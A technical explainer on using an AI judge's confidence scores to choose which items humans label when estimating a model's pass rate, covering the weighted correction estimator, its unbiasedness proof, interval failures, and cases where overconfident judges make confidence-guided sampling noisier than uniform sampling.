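# Selective human labeling when an AI judge's confidence does not match its errors

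## How an AI judge's confidence decides which items humans label

Developers of AI systems often use one language model, called an AI judge, to grade the outputs of another. The judge reads an item (for example, a question and its answer, or a whole customer conversation) and returns a verdict such as pass or fail. It costs little per item and can grade an entire test set, whereas human graders are expensive and may get through only a few hundred items. In selective human labeling, the judge grades every item, humans grade a small share of them, and a statistical formula uses the disagreements between human and judge to correct the judge's average. Evaluators often send humans mainly the items on which the judge reports low confidence, because they expect human labels to help most where the judge is likely to be wrong.

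The correction is necessary because, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains, the plain average of a judge's verdicts is generally a biased estimate of the true pass rate. Evaluators also typically publish that average without a confidence interval. Grading more items makes the average more precise but does not reduce the bias. *Uncertainty scores available*, a tutorial for the statistics package glide-py, simulates a chat assistant that makes things up in 10% of its conversations and a lenient judge that grades 2,200 of them. The judge's average is 4.7%, with a narrow 95% interval of 3.8% to 5.6% that excludes the true rate. The simulation's 183 human labels alone give 7.5%, with an interval of 3.7% to 11.3%, which includes the true rate but is too wide to show that the rate exceeds 5%.

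In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) describe an evaluator choosing between a cheap "weak rater" and an expensive "strong rater" on a fixed budget. The evaluator wants an unbiased estimate of the average strong rating, with as little variance as the budget allows. Variance here is how widely the estimate would scatter if the evaluator repeated the process with new random picks.

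### The estimate, step by step

Take a test set of n items, numbered i = 1 to n, on which an evaluator wants a model's pass rate. Four quantities belong to each item:

- fᵢ is the judge's verdict, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The evaluator has it for every item.
- Yᵢ is the human label, on the same scale, which the evaluator treats as the truth. It exists only for the items that humans grade.
- πᵢ is the inclusion probability, the chance that item i goes to a human. The evaluator sets it before seeing any human label, and it can differ from item to item.
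- ξᵢ records the outcome of a weighted coin flip: 1 if the item does go to a human, 0 if it does not.

The inclusion probabilities add up to the labeling budget, which is the expected number of human labels.

The evaluator starts by averaging the judge's verdicts over all n items. For each labeled item, the next step is to subtract the verdict from the human label. The difference Yᵢ − fᵢ is 0 where human and judge agree, −1 where the judge passed an item that the human failed, and +1 in the opposite case. The evaluator divides each difference by the item's inclusion probability, adds up the results, divides the sum by n and adds it to the average verdict. As a formula:

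estimate = (1/n) × Σ [ fᵢ + (Yᵢ − fᵢ) × ξᵢ / πᵢ ]

Dividing by πᵢ is the same as multiplying by the weight 1/πᵢ. An item with a one-in-five chance of reaching a human has a weight of 5 because, on average, it represents itself and four similar items that were not randomly selected. When the human and the judge agree on an item, its correction is zero whatever its weight.

Suppose an evaluator has five items and can have humans label only two of them. The table shows the judge's claimed uncertainty u, which is the chance of error that its confidence implies. For example, a judge that is 95% confident in a verdict has a claimed uncertainty of 0.05.

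| Item | Verdict f | Claimed uncertainty u | Inclusion probability π | Weight 1/π | Human label Y, if collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 1.67 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 5 | 1 |

The judge passes four items out of five, a pass rate of 0.8. The true pass rate is 0.6, because the judge is wrong about item 3. Suppose the coin flips send items 3 and 4 to a human. Item 4 contributes (0 − 0) / 0.6 = 0, and item 3 contributes (0 − 1) / 0.8 = −1.25. The estimate is 0.8 − 1.25/5 = 0.55. If the flips had not selected item 3, every human label would have agreed with the judge and the estimate would have stayed at 0.8. Item 3 is sent to a human 80% of the time, so over many repetitions the estimate averages 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.6, the true rate. The estimate averages to the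 true rate for any inclusion probabilities above zero, however poor the judge.

### Two ways to spend the labels

Under uniform sampling, every item has the same inclusion probability. In the five-item case, that probability is 0.4 and the weight is 2.5, so the estimate is 0.3 if a human labels item 3 and 0.8 otherwise. The long-run average is again 0.6, but the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.24, compared with 0.10 under the probabilities in the table. Uniform sampling ignores the judge's confidence but still uses its verdicts in the estimate.

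The probabilities in the table come from confidence-guided sampling, in which an item's inclusion probability π rises with its claimed uncertainty u. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) make π proportional to u by dividing u by its average and multiplying by the share of items the budget covers. In the five-item case, the average u is 0.10 and the budget covers 40% of the items, so each π is four times u. They describe u as the model's best estimate of the size of its own error. For a yes-or-no label, they compute u as twice the smaller of p and 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to "yes". The factor of two cancels when u is divided by its average. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) apply the rule to a language model that is asked for its confidence, and set π proportional to one minus the confidence it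 states.

Proportional scaling can push a probability above 1. If the average claimed uncertainty is 0.02 and the budget covers 5% of the items, an item with u = 0.5 would get a labeling probability of 1.25. Angelopoulos and colleagues avoid this by always sending items above a certain uncertainty to the costly rater and dividing the remaining budget among the other items in proportion to their uncertainty. The probability π must also stay above zero. If an evaluator sends humans every item below some confidence cutoff and none above it, no label can correct errors above the cutoff, so the method no longer applies.

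Independent coin flips also leave the number of labels to chance. The glide-py simulation set a budget of 200 labels and drew 183. Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, object that a lab with a fixed budget cannot exceed it and wastes whatever it leaves unused, and that the varying count adds variance. They use a method from survey statistics that in effect redraws the whole set of flips until it selects exactly the right number of items, with the flip probabilities adjusted so that each item keeps its intended inclusion probability. They prove that in large samples this is never worse than independent flips. The weights don't change, so the arithmetic above still applies.

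Researchers compare sampling rules by effective sample size, which is the number of labels a baseline would need to match a method's accuracy. The baseline differs from paper to paper, so the figures mean little unless the baseline is stated.

- Li and colleagues compare with uniform sampling that still uses the model's predictions. Their figure isolates what the choice of items contributes, and a value below the actual budget means that the choice did harm.
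- Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, compare with randomly chosen human labels and no predictions at all, so the method gets credit for the predictions as well as for the choice of items.
- glide-py compares with human labels alone, chosen by the same uncertainty scores. On that baseline the 183 labels in its simulation count as 208, a gain that comes from the judge's verdicts.

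Whether confidence-guided labeling appears to help can depend on the baseline. Suppose 200 confidence-guided labels are as accurate as 300 randomly chosen human labels without a judge, while 200 uniformly sampled labels combined with the judge's verdicts would have matched 360. Gligorić and colleagues' definition gives an effective sample size of 300. Li and colleagues' definition gives roughly 167, which is fewer than the 200 labels collected.

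### Older than AI judges

Survey statisticians have long divided each sampled value by its inclusion probability, so that a sampled household counts for more if it had a small chance of selection. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, the basic form of inverse-probability weighting. The generalized difference estimator, which Skalnes and Oberst trace to a 1976 paper by Cassel and colleagues, applies the same weighting to the errors of a prediction instead of the raw answers, then adds back the average prediction. Robins and colleagues arrived at the same structure in 1994 while working on missing data. Their augmented inverse-probability weighting predicts every outcome, then corrects the result with the weighted errors on the observed outcomes. According to *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the choice of prediction function affects precision but not unbiasedness.

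Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced the machine-learning version in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. They average a model's predictions over a large unlabeled set and subtract its average error on a small labeled one, a correction they call the rectifier. They also extend the idea from averages to medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients. In *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, Mozer (2026) shows that for an average the formula is algebraically the same as the one from 1976, and criticizes the newer literature for not fully crediting the earlier work. That criticism is a little harsh on the 2023 paper, where Angelopoulos and colleagues name the difference estimator themselves.

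In 2024, Zrnic and Candès added the use of the model's uncertainty to decide which labels to collect. They describe their estimator as essentially augmented inverse-probability weighting, with inclusion probabilities taken from the model's certainty. Under uniform sampling, it reduces to prediction-powered inference. The correction therefore has half a century of theory behind it. Using the confidence score to choose items is newer, and whether the score is good enough for that purpose is an empirical question.

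### Calibration and ranking

A judge is calibrated if its claimed uncertainty matches its actual error rate at each level of confidence. When it claims an uncertainty of 0.10, about one verdict in ten should be wrong. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes calibration from discrimination, which requires only that correct answers tend to receive higher confidence than incorrect ones. Discrimination is usually measured by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence separates correct from incorrect answers no better than guessing.

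Good calibration and the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones do not imply each other. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) shows this with one right answer and one wrong one. A model that gives both a confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, since half its answers are right, but its scores don't distinguish between them. A model that gives the right answer slightly more confidence ranks the two perfectly, but it is badly overconfident if both scores are high.

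Researchers sometimes call confidence scores calibrated when they mean that the scores rank items by accuracy. Gligorić and colleagues, for example, report that their language model's confidence scores are calibrated, "meaning that higher confidence scores correspond to higher accuracy". Scores can meet this definition whether a stated confidence of 95% goes with an error rate of 5% or 25%.

The gap matters for choosing labels because inclusion probabilities depend on the size of u as well as its order. Suppose a judge's estimated error rates are 0.01 on easy items and 0.30 on hard ones, while its actual error rates are 0.15 and 0.30. The order is right, but a hard item is thirty times as likely as an easy one to be sent to a human, even though the judge errs on it only twice as often. Now suppose the estimates are 0.05 and 0.15 and the actual rates are 0.10 and 0.30. Both estimates are half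 the actual rate, but scaling to the budget cancels this common factor, so the inclusion probabilities are the same as they would be with accurate estimates. Confidence-guided sampling therefore needs the ratios between estimates to be about right, which is a stricter requirement than correct ranking but slightly looser than full calibration.

Rescaling the judge's confidence scores afterwards can make them better match how often it is right, but cannot make them rank items by likelihood of error if they didn't already. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) proves this limit for every rescaling of a single score that preserves its order.

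### Ten thousand items, two levels of confidence

A larger test set might have 10,000 items and a budget of 500 human labels. The judge reports an uncertainty of 0.40 on 2,000 items (the uncertain group) and 0.02 on the other 8,000 (the confident group). If these values matched its actual error rates, the judge would be wrong on 800 items in the uncertain group and 160 in the confident group.

The claimed uncertainties add up to 960. If 500 labels are spread in proportion to claimed uncertainty u, each item's inclusion probability is (500/960)u, or about 0.52u. This is 0.208 for each item in the uncertain group and 0.0104 for each item in the confident group.

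| | Uncertain group | Confident group |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Claimed uncertainty u | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Confidence-guided: inclusion probability π | 0.208 | 0.0104 |
| Confidence-guided: weight 1/π | 4.8 | 96 |
| Confidence-guided: expected labels | 417 | 83 |
| Uniform: inclusion probability π | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Uniform: weight 1/π | 20 | 20 |
| Uniform: expected labels | 100 | 400 |

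If an independent coin flip decides whether humans label each item, the total will usually be within about 20 labels of 500. Confidence-guided sampling puts five-sixths of the labels on the fifth of the items where the judge is less confident. Humans label about 83 items in the confident group, and each of those labels represents 96 items.

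## Why the estimate stays unbiased while its interval can mislead

A short proof shows why the estimate is unbiased for any judge. Take a single item with verdict f, human label Y and inclusion probability π. With probability π a human labels the item, and the correction is (Y − f)/π. Otherwise the correction is zero. Over many repetitions, the correction averages

π × (Y − f)/π + (1 − π) × 0 = Y − f

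and adding the verdict f leaves Y. Every item therefore contributes its human label on average, even though most runs never collect that label. The average of all n contributions is the true pass rate.

The judge's accuracy does not bias the estimate because the verdict enters the sum twice, with opposite signs. Its confidence does not bias the estimate either, because it affects only π, which cancels against the weight 1/π. The proof adds up each item's expected value, so the coin flips need not be independent, and it also covers the fixed-size selection that Skalnes and Oberst propose.

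The proof also covers a common refinement. Gligorić and colleagues multiply the verdict by a number λ between 0 and 1 in both places where it appears, which gives a poor judge less influence on the estimate. The verdict still cancels for any λ set in advance. But they choose λ from the collected labels to make the estimate as precise as possible, and they state their guarantee for the limit of large samples.

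### What the proof assumes

Every item's inclusion probability π must be above zero, and the evaluator must know it because the formula divides by it. Once π is set, chance alone must decide whether a human labels the item. π may depend on anything the evaluator knows beforehand, such as the judge's confidence or the item's length, but the draw must not depend on the human label.

The guarantee depends on this random draw because the labels alone barely narrow the range of possible accuracies. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) calculates that range for the case where nothing is known about how the evaluator selected the labels. With 500 labels on 10,000 outputs, the other 9,500 could all be right or all be wrong, so the range is 95 percentage points wide.

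Evaluators don't have to fix every inclusion probability π at the start. In Zrnic and Candès's method, an evaluator works through the items one at a time, updating the predictive model and the sampling rule along the way. The estimate stays unbiased as long as each item's verdict and inclusion probability depend only on earlier items and their labels. Gligorić and colleagues use this flexibility to retrain a small model, which predicts the language model's error from its stated confidence, after each batch of about 50 or 100 items.

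Using the same labels to improve the judge and then correct its verdicts can make the interval too short. Suppose an evaluator collects 500 labels, improves the judge with them, grades every item again, and then corrects the new verdicts with the same 500 labels. Each labeled item's verdict now depends on its own label, so the judge will look more accurate on those 500 items than on the rest. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) simulates this kind of double use. The bias stayed close to zero, but the intervals were far too short. When a tenth of the items had labels, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so about 58% of the time. With three-tenths labeled, they did so 91% of the time. The usual remedy is cross-fitting, in which the evaluator trains on one part of the labels and computes corrections on another. In the same simulation, intervals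 from cross-fitting contained the true value close to 95% of the time once a fifth of the items had labels.

Working through items in order carries another risk, because an evaluator who stops when the budget runs out gives every later item zero probability of being labeled. Zrnic and Candès limit each item's probability according to how many fewer labels have been collected than an even pace would allow, so their rule can also reach zero. They keep the probability positive by mixing in some uniform sampling.

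### How labeling in practice breaks the conditions

**Zero probabilities.** If π is proportional to claimed uncertainty, an item that the judge grades with a confidence of exactly 1 never goes to a human. Some common ways of asking for confidence allow this. Choi and colleagues asked models for a whole number from 1 to 100. In the five-item example, suppose the judge had been fully confident about item 3, its only mistake. No human would label item 3, and every other correction is zero, so the estimate would be 0.8 in every run, while the true pass rate is 0.6, even if humans labeled the other four items more often.

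Labeling only the least confident items acts as a confidence cutoff, so errors among the other items stay uncorrected. In the ten-thousand-item example, the 500 least confident items all come from the uncertain group of 2,000. The judge's stated uncertainty is the same for all 2,000, so the evaluator might choose 500 of them at random and correctly give each a weight of 4. That corrects the estimate for the uncertain group, but the confident group gets no labels. If the judge's 160 errors there are all items it passed and a human would have failed, the overall estimate is 1.6 points too high on average.

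The bias is much larger if the evaluator treats those 500 labels as a random sample of the whole test set. The judge is wrong on about 40% of them, compared with 9.6% of all items. If all its errors are undeserved passes, the evaluator subtracts about 40 points instead of the correct 9.6, so the estimate is about 30 points too low.

Choi and colleagues connect the problem to verification bias, a term from medical testing for the bias that arises when doctors confirm the diagnosis for some kinds of patients more often than for others. The researchers avoid it by sorting a model's answers into bands by the model's own stated confidence, checking a random sample from each band, and weighting each band's accuracy by its size. This method uses no judge, and the confidence scores need not be calibrated because they only determine the bands. They tested it on answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to MMLU-Pro,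 a multiple-choice benchmark, with 5,000 simulated audits for each combination of label budget and way of dividing the labels among bands. The bias stayed near zero, but with 200 labels, the typical error was 2.5 points when each band received labels in proportion to its size and 4.6 points when every band received the same number.

**Capped weights.** In the ten-thousand-item example, each labeled item in the confident group has a weight of 96, and an evaluator may cap the weights to limit the influence of any one label. With a cap of 48, each labeled error in the confident group counts for half of what it should. Half of the 1.6 points therefore stays in the estimate, a bias of 0.8 points that repeating the process does not reduce.

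In return, estimates vary less from run to run. Statisticians often accept this trade in importance sampling, which reweights draws from one distribution to learn about another. When the raw weights have very large or infinite variance, *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) recommends replacing them with more stable ones. In its simulations with infinite variance, the estimate from raw weights still made big jumps after 100,000 draws.

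An evaluator can limit the weights without biasing the estimate by raising every inclusion probability below 1/48 to 1/48 before drawing the sample. Dividing by the raised probabilities then keeps every weight at 48 or less. The extra labels for the confident group have to come from the uncertain group.

**Missing labels.** Human graders skip items, run out of time or lack the expertise to decide. Gligorić and colleagues warn that their method can give misleading results when researchers do not fully control the labeling, as in languages where annotations are hard to get. If graders leave some selected items unlabeled, the chance of receiving a label is π multiplied by the chance that the grader returns it, so dividing by π alone makes the correction too small. Suppose graders return every label where the judge is right but only 70% where it is wrong, because those items are harder. An evaluator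 who treats the missing items as never selected recovers only 70% of the correction. With 960 undeserved passes in 10,000 items, the estimate is 2.9 points too high.

### When a single run misses the confident errors

Even if every condition holds, the estimate is right only on average, and an evaluator usually runs the selection only once. The confidence interval is supposed to show how far off that one result might be. To compute it, the evaluator divides the variance of the n contributions f + (Y − f)ξ/π by n and takes the square root to get the standard error. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate.

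The factor of 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem, by which the average of many contributions roughly follows a bell curve. For the one-at-a-time version of the method, Zrnic and Candès assume the Lindeberg condition, which keeps any one contribution from dominating the total variance. It requires that, for any threshold proportional to the square root of n, the part of the variance from contributions beyond that threshold shrinks towards zero as n grows. The theorem holds under weaker conditions if the evaluator fixes the rule in advance, but it still describes only what happens as the test set grows and gives no number of labels at which the interval becomes reliable. Li and colleagues likewise prove their results for large samples and rely on experiments for smaller ones.

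A change to the ten-thousand-item example shows how badly the approximation can fail. The figures were calculated for this report and are not a published result. Suppose the judge's stated uncertainty on the 8,000 confident items is 0.001 instead of 0.02, while its true error rate there is still 2%. The stated uncertainties across all items now add up to 808. With a budget of 500 labels, each confident item has an inclusion probability of 0.00062 and a weight of 1,616. Humans label about 495 uncertain items and 5 confident ones.

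The confident group still contains 160 errors. The chance that humans label none of them is (1 − 0.00062)¹⁶⁰, or about 91%. Suppose all 160 are undeserved passes and the true pass rate is 60%. The table shows what the evaluator would typically see, depending on how many of these errors humans label.

| Confident errors labeled | Share of runs | Typical estimate | Computed standard error | Typical 95% interval |
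|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% | 61.6% | 0.7 points | 60.2% to 63.0% |
| One | 9.0% | 45.4% | 16 points | 14% to 77% |
| Two | 0.4% | 29.3% | 23 points | −16% to 74% |

The estimates average 60%, as proved. But in about nine runs in ten, the estimate is typically 1.6 points too high, with a standard error of only 0.7 points. In the remaining runs it is usually about 15 points too low, which balances the average. Over all runs, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 5 points, seven times the standard error that the evaluator computes in a typical run. The computed figure is too small because the labels in a typical run don't include the errors that cause almost all of this variation.

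The estimate also varies by about half a point depending on which uncertain items humans happen to label, so some runs in the first row still produce an interval that includes 60%. Across all runs, the interval includes the true pass rate about 38% of the time instead of 95%. If the confident errors went in both directions, they would partly cancel, and the typical estimate would be closer to the true rate.

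The example is also far from meeting the Lindeberg condition. The square root of 10,000 is 100, while a single labeled error in the confident group contributes about 1,600, and such contributions account for about 98% of the variance. The normal approximation would improve slowly with more data. The evaluator would need about a million items and 50,000 labels to expect even ten labeled errors from the confident group.

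Accurate confidence makes the problem less common but does not remove it. In the original version of the example, if the judge's confidence is accurate, humans find an average of 1.7 errors among the about 83 confident items they label. In about 19% of runs they find none, and in those runs the estimate is again typically 1.6 points too high, with a standard error of about 0.7 points.

Researchers have long known of this problem in importance sampling. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, point out that an estimate can be correct on average and still fluctuate widely, and that the sample variance is an unreliable sign of whether it has settled down. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) describes how this happens when estimating a small probability. If every draw happens to have a moderate weight, the sample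 variance looks reassuringly small while the estimate may be far too low. In selective labeling, this means underestimating the number of confident errors.

Chatterjee and Diaconis also derive how many draws are needed to estimate a rare event. If we treat the labels as independent draws, their formula gives about 5,000 for the 160 confident errors in the modified example, but the evaluator has only 500.

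An evaluator can find a warning sign by looking at each group's labels separately. In the typical bad run, humans label five confident items and agree with the judge on all of them. That would happen 5% of the time even if the judge were wrong on 45% of the confident group, so five agreements are very weak evidence that the group is nearly free of errors.

### Coverage when labels are scarce

Coverage is the share of repeated runs in which the interval contains the true value. In published tests with moderate labeling budgets, coverage was close to the target. With 500 labels and a target of 90%, Gligorić and colleagues measured coverage of 91% to 97% across five tasks.

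These figures probably make the intervals look slightly better than they are. Researchers usually treat the result on the fully labeled data set as the truth, but the standard interval also allows for the chance that the data set differs from the population it came from. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) explains that this can make coverage look too high, especially when humans label a substantial share of the items. In the modified example, the standard error in a typical run would fall from 0.7 to 0.5 points if it covered only the uncertainty about these 10,000 items. Each of Gligorić and colleagues' figures also comes from 100 trials, so chance could move it by about three points.

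A more serious limitation is that these tests rarely involved inclusion probabilities near zero. Gligorić and colleagues found that the language model's stated confidence was rarely 100%, and they used a learned error model instead of the raw scores. Zrnic and Candès generally mixed in uniform sampling, though they added very little in their census experiment because their error model rarely predicted very small errors. Good coverage under these conditions does not show that the interval works when a judge's stated uncertainty is 0.001 but its error rate is 0.02.

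Evidence from smaller budgets is mixed. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) tests intervals on video frames, with many frames from each broadcast. Coverage was between 93% and 95% in every setting except one where few broadcasts had labels. There it fell to 88%, compared with 90% for an estimate from human labels alone. Intervals that treated frames from the same broadcast as independent contained the true value in only 25% to 54% of runs. Coverage could also fall this way in an AI evaluation that has many answers to each question and treats them as independent.

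*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports better results from simulations of judges with accuracies between 60% and 80%. Coverage stayed near the target at every labeling budget for all the methods that corrected the judge's verdicts. One of these methods tended to produce intervals that were too wide when labels were few, so scarce labels do not always make intervals too narrow. However, confidence-guided sampling can leave one group with too few labels even when the total looks ample. The modified example has 500 labels, but only five come from the group that makes up 80% of the test set.

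Some intervals are valid at any sample size, but they can be very wide. Choi and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to differ from the true average without assuming a bell curve. In the modified example, with 495 labels in one group and 5 in the other, the inequality gives a 95% margin of 49 points either way for the judge's error rate. Dividing the same 500 labels in proportion to group size would reduce the margin to 6 points.

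Zrnic and Candès also demonstrate an interval that does not rely on large samples. It requires a known limit on the size of any contribution, and therefore a known minimum for π. In their test on survey data, the intervals covered the true value more often than the target rate because they were wider than necessary. In the modified example, the method would have to allow for contributions of about 1,600 for a quantity that lies between 0 and 1.

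## When confidence-guided sampling is noisier than uniform sampling

Evaluators use confidence-guided sampling because they expect the estimate to vary less from run to run than it would with the same number of uniformly sampled labels. This benefit depends on how the judge's reported uncertainty relates to its actual errors. In the ten-thousand-item example, suppose the judge's confidence scores imply a 2% error rate on its confident verdicts, but the actual rate is 10%. The confidence-guided estimate is then noisier than the uniform one, and even than a plain average of 500 human labels with no judge.

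### The variance formula

Zrnic and Candès give the variance of the estimate as

variance = (1/n) × ( Var(Y) + E[ (Y − f)² × (1/π − 1) ] )

Here E[ ] is an average over items, and Var(Y) is the variance of the human labels. For pass-or-fail labels, Var(Y) is the pass rate times the fail rate.

The first term is the variance that would remain if humans labeled every item. It arises because the n test items are a sample of the questions a model might face, so an evaluator who cares only about these n items can drop it. The second term is the variance added by labeling only some items, and it comes from the coin flips that decide which ones. The outcome ξ of each flip is 1 with probability π, so its variance is π(1 − π). Dividing ξ by π divides the variance by π², which leaves (1 − π)/π, or 1/π − 1. Multiplying by the correction Y − f then multiplies the variance by (Y − f)².

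An item therefore adds nothing to the second term if the judge agrees with the human or if the item is certain to be labeled. A wrong verdict adds 4 if the item has a 20% chance of being labeled, and 99 if it has a 1% chance.

For the five-item test set, where the judge is wrong only about item 3, the second term is (1/0.8 − 1)/25 = 0.01. This is the square of the standard deviation of 0.10 given earlier.

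The sampling rule affects only one term in the formula, E[(Y − f)²/π]. If e² is the expected squared error on a given kind of item, this term becomes E[e²/π]. When verdicts and labels are both 0 or 1, the squared error is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one, so e² is the judge's error rate on that kind of item. The variance ratio is E[e²/π] under a given rule divided by its value under uniform sampling.

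### The best inclusion probabilities

With a fixed budget, raising π for some items means lowering it for others. A small increase in an item's π reduces e²/π at a rate of e²/π², where e² is the item's expected squared error. If that rate is higher in one group than in another, moving some labels to the first group lowers the variance. The variance is lowest when the rate is the same for all items, which happens when π is proportional to e.

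Li and colleagues prove this with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, using estimated errors in place of the true ones. Applied to the true errors, it says that

(E[e])² = (E[ (e/√π) × √π ])² ≤ E[e²/π] × E[π]

The average π is the budget share b, so the minimum of E[e²/π] is (E[e])²/b, reached when π is proportional to e. Zrnic and Candès call this an oracle rule, because an evaluator who knew e exactly would already know a great deal about the answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues derive the same square-root rule for choosing between a cheap and an expensive rater. Survey statisticians call the idea Neyman allocation, which sets each group's sample size in proportion to the group's size times its standard deviation.

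Dividing the minimum by the uniform value gives the best possible variance ratio:

(E[e])² / E[e²] = 1 − Var(e) / E[e²]

Even perfect knowledge of the judge's errors therefore helps only to the extent that the size of those errors varies between items. In simulations by Angelopoulos and colleagues, their rule gained nothing over a fixed sampling rate when the cheap rater was equally unreliable on every item. They also note that yes-or-no ratings limit the gain, because the error rate of a rater that is accurate overall can vary only a little between items.

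Their real data fit the same pattern. In one test they estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1, with a small fine-tuned language model as the cheap rater and a larger one as the costly rater. Choosing items by uncertainty did only slightly better than sampling at a fixed rate, because the cheap rater's estimated uncertainty varied little. The advantage was much larger when they kept only the most uncertain and least uncertain quarters of the comparisons. A version of the rule that used the true errors often did considerably better still, so part of the shortfall also came from poor uncertainty estimates.

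### The variance ratio when π is proportional to claimed uncertainty

The author derived the ratio and the condition in this subsection, as well as the figures for the ten-thousand-item example, from the published variance formula.

Confidence-guided sampling sets π = b × u/E[u]. Substituting this into E[e²/π] gives E[u] × E[e²/u]/b. Under uniform sampling, π is b for every item, and the same quantity is E[e²]/b. Dividing one by the other gives

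variance ratio = E[u] × E[e²/u] / E[e²]

The budget cancels, so the ratio is the same for 100 labels as for 500, as long as no inclusion probability reaches 1. The rest of the section also assumes this.

The quantity e²/u compares the judge's actual errors with its claims. For 0/1 verdicts it is the actual error rate divided by the claimed one. It equals 1 where the judge's claim is accurate and 5 where the judge errs five times as often as it claims. Because e² is the product of u and e²/u, its average is

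E[e²] = E[u] × E[e²/u] + Cov(u, e²/u)

The covariance is positive if the two quantities tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Rearranging gives

variance ratio = 1 − Cov(u, e²/u) / E[e²]

The ratio exceeds 1 exactly when u and e²/u are negatively correlated, so confidence-guided sampling is noisier than uniform sampling when the judge understates its errors most where it is most confident.

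Understating every error by the same factor does no harm, because scaling u to the budget removes the factor. In the formula, e²/u is then the same for all items, so its covariance with u is zero and the ratio is 1.

Confidence-guided sampling can be noisier than uniform sampling even when the judge's confidence ranks items correctly. Li and colleagues simulated a data set with two regions, in which errors averaged about 1 and about 2. Their deliberately poor error estimates of 0.5 and 2.5 put the regions in the right order but differed by a factor of five, while the errors differed by only a factor of about two. Sampling 1,400 labels in proportion to these estimates was only as accurate as sampling 1,213 uniformly, which is 13% fewer.

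A small shift from uniform sampling towards confidence-guided sampling may reduce the variance even when a complete switch would increase it. Li and colleagues show that a small shift lowers the variance if items with higher inclusion probabilities also tend to have larger squared errors. An overconfident judge can easily meet this condition, since it only has to be wrong more often where it is less confident.

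### An overconfident judge in the ten-thousand-item example

The judge's confidence implies an error rate of 0.40 on 2,000 items and 0.02 on the other 8,000, and the budget is 500 labels. We assume the 0.40 is accurate and compare two possible true error rates for the 8,000 confident items, 0.02 and 0.10.

If the claim is accurate, e²/u is 1 in both groups. The average error rate and the average claimed uncertainty are both 0.096, so the variance ratio is 0.096 × 1/0.096 = 1.00, which means confidence-guided sampling is no better than uniform sampling.

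If the true rate is 0.10, the judge makes 800 errors in the confident group instead of 160. The overall error rate rises to 0.16. The value of e²/u is 1 in the uncertain group and 5 in the confident group, an average of 4.2. The variance ratio is 0.096 × 4.2/0.16 = 2.52.

The table shows how much each of the two groups contributes to E[e²/π] and gives the standard error of the estimate for a true pass rate of 0.6. It also includes a square-root rule, which sets π proportional to √u.

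| Confident group's error rate | Sampling rule | From uncertain group | From confident group | Total | Variance ratio | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02, as claimed | Uniform | 1.60 | 0.32 | 1.92 | 1.00 | 1.4 points |
| 0.02, as claimed | Proportional to u | 0.38 | 1.54 | 1.92 | 1.00 | 1.4 points |
| 0.02, as claimed | Proportional to √u | 0.61 | 0.54 | 1.15 | 0.60 | 1.1 points |
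| 0.10 | Uniform | 1.60 | 1.60 | 3.20 | 1.00 | 1.8 points |
| 0.10 | Proportional to u | 0.38 | 7.68 | 8.06 | 2.52 | 2.9 points |
| 0.10 | Proportional to √u | 0.61 | 2.71 | 3.32 | 1.04 | 1.8 points |

With the overconfident judge, confidence-guided sampling reduces the uncertain group's contribution from 1.60 to 0.38, as intended, but raises the confident group's from 1.60 to 7.68. Humans label about 83 items in the confident group and find about 8 errors, each of which stands for 96 items. Under uniform sampling, they label about 400 items in that group and find about 40 errors, each of which stands for 20. An estimate of the group's 800 errors is much less accurate when it is based on 8 observed errors than on 40.

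The average of 500 randomly chosen human labels, with no judge, has a standard error of √(0.24/500), or about 2.2 points. Adding the judge's verdicts lowers the standard error to 1.8 points if the evaluator samples uniformly, but raises it to 2.9 points if the evaluator samples by the judge's confidence, which is worse than ignoring the judge altogether. The 500 confidence-guided labels have an effective sample size of only 198 relative to uniform sampling with the same verdicts, and 295 relative to human labels alone.

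Although the judge's confidence is misleading in this example, its verdicts are still useful. Under uniform sampling, they lower the variance whenever the average squared error E[e²] is smaller than Var(Y), and here the two values are 0.16 and 0.24. Angelopoulos and colleagues derive nearly the same threshold for deciding whether a cheap rater is worth using, but theirs is slightly lower because it accounts for the rater's cost.

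Confidence-guided sampling would still be noisier than uniform sampling if exactly 500 labels were drawn instead of leaving the number to chance. If all the judge's errors are undeserved passes, fixing the number lowers both variances by about the same amount. The uniform variance is already smaller, so the ratio of confidence-guided to uniform variance rises to about 2.8.

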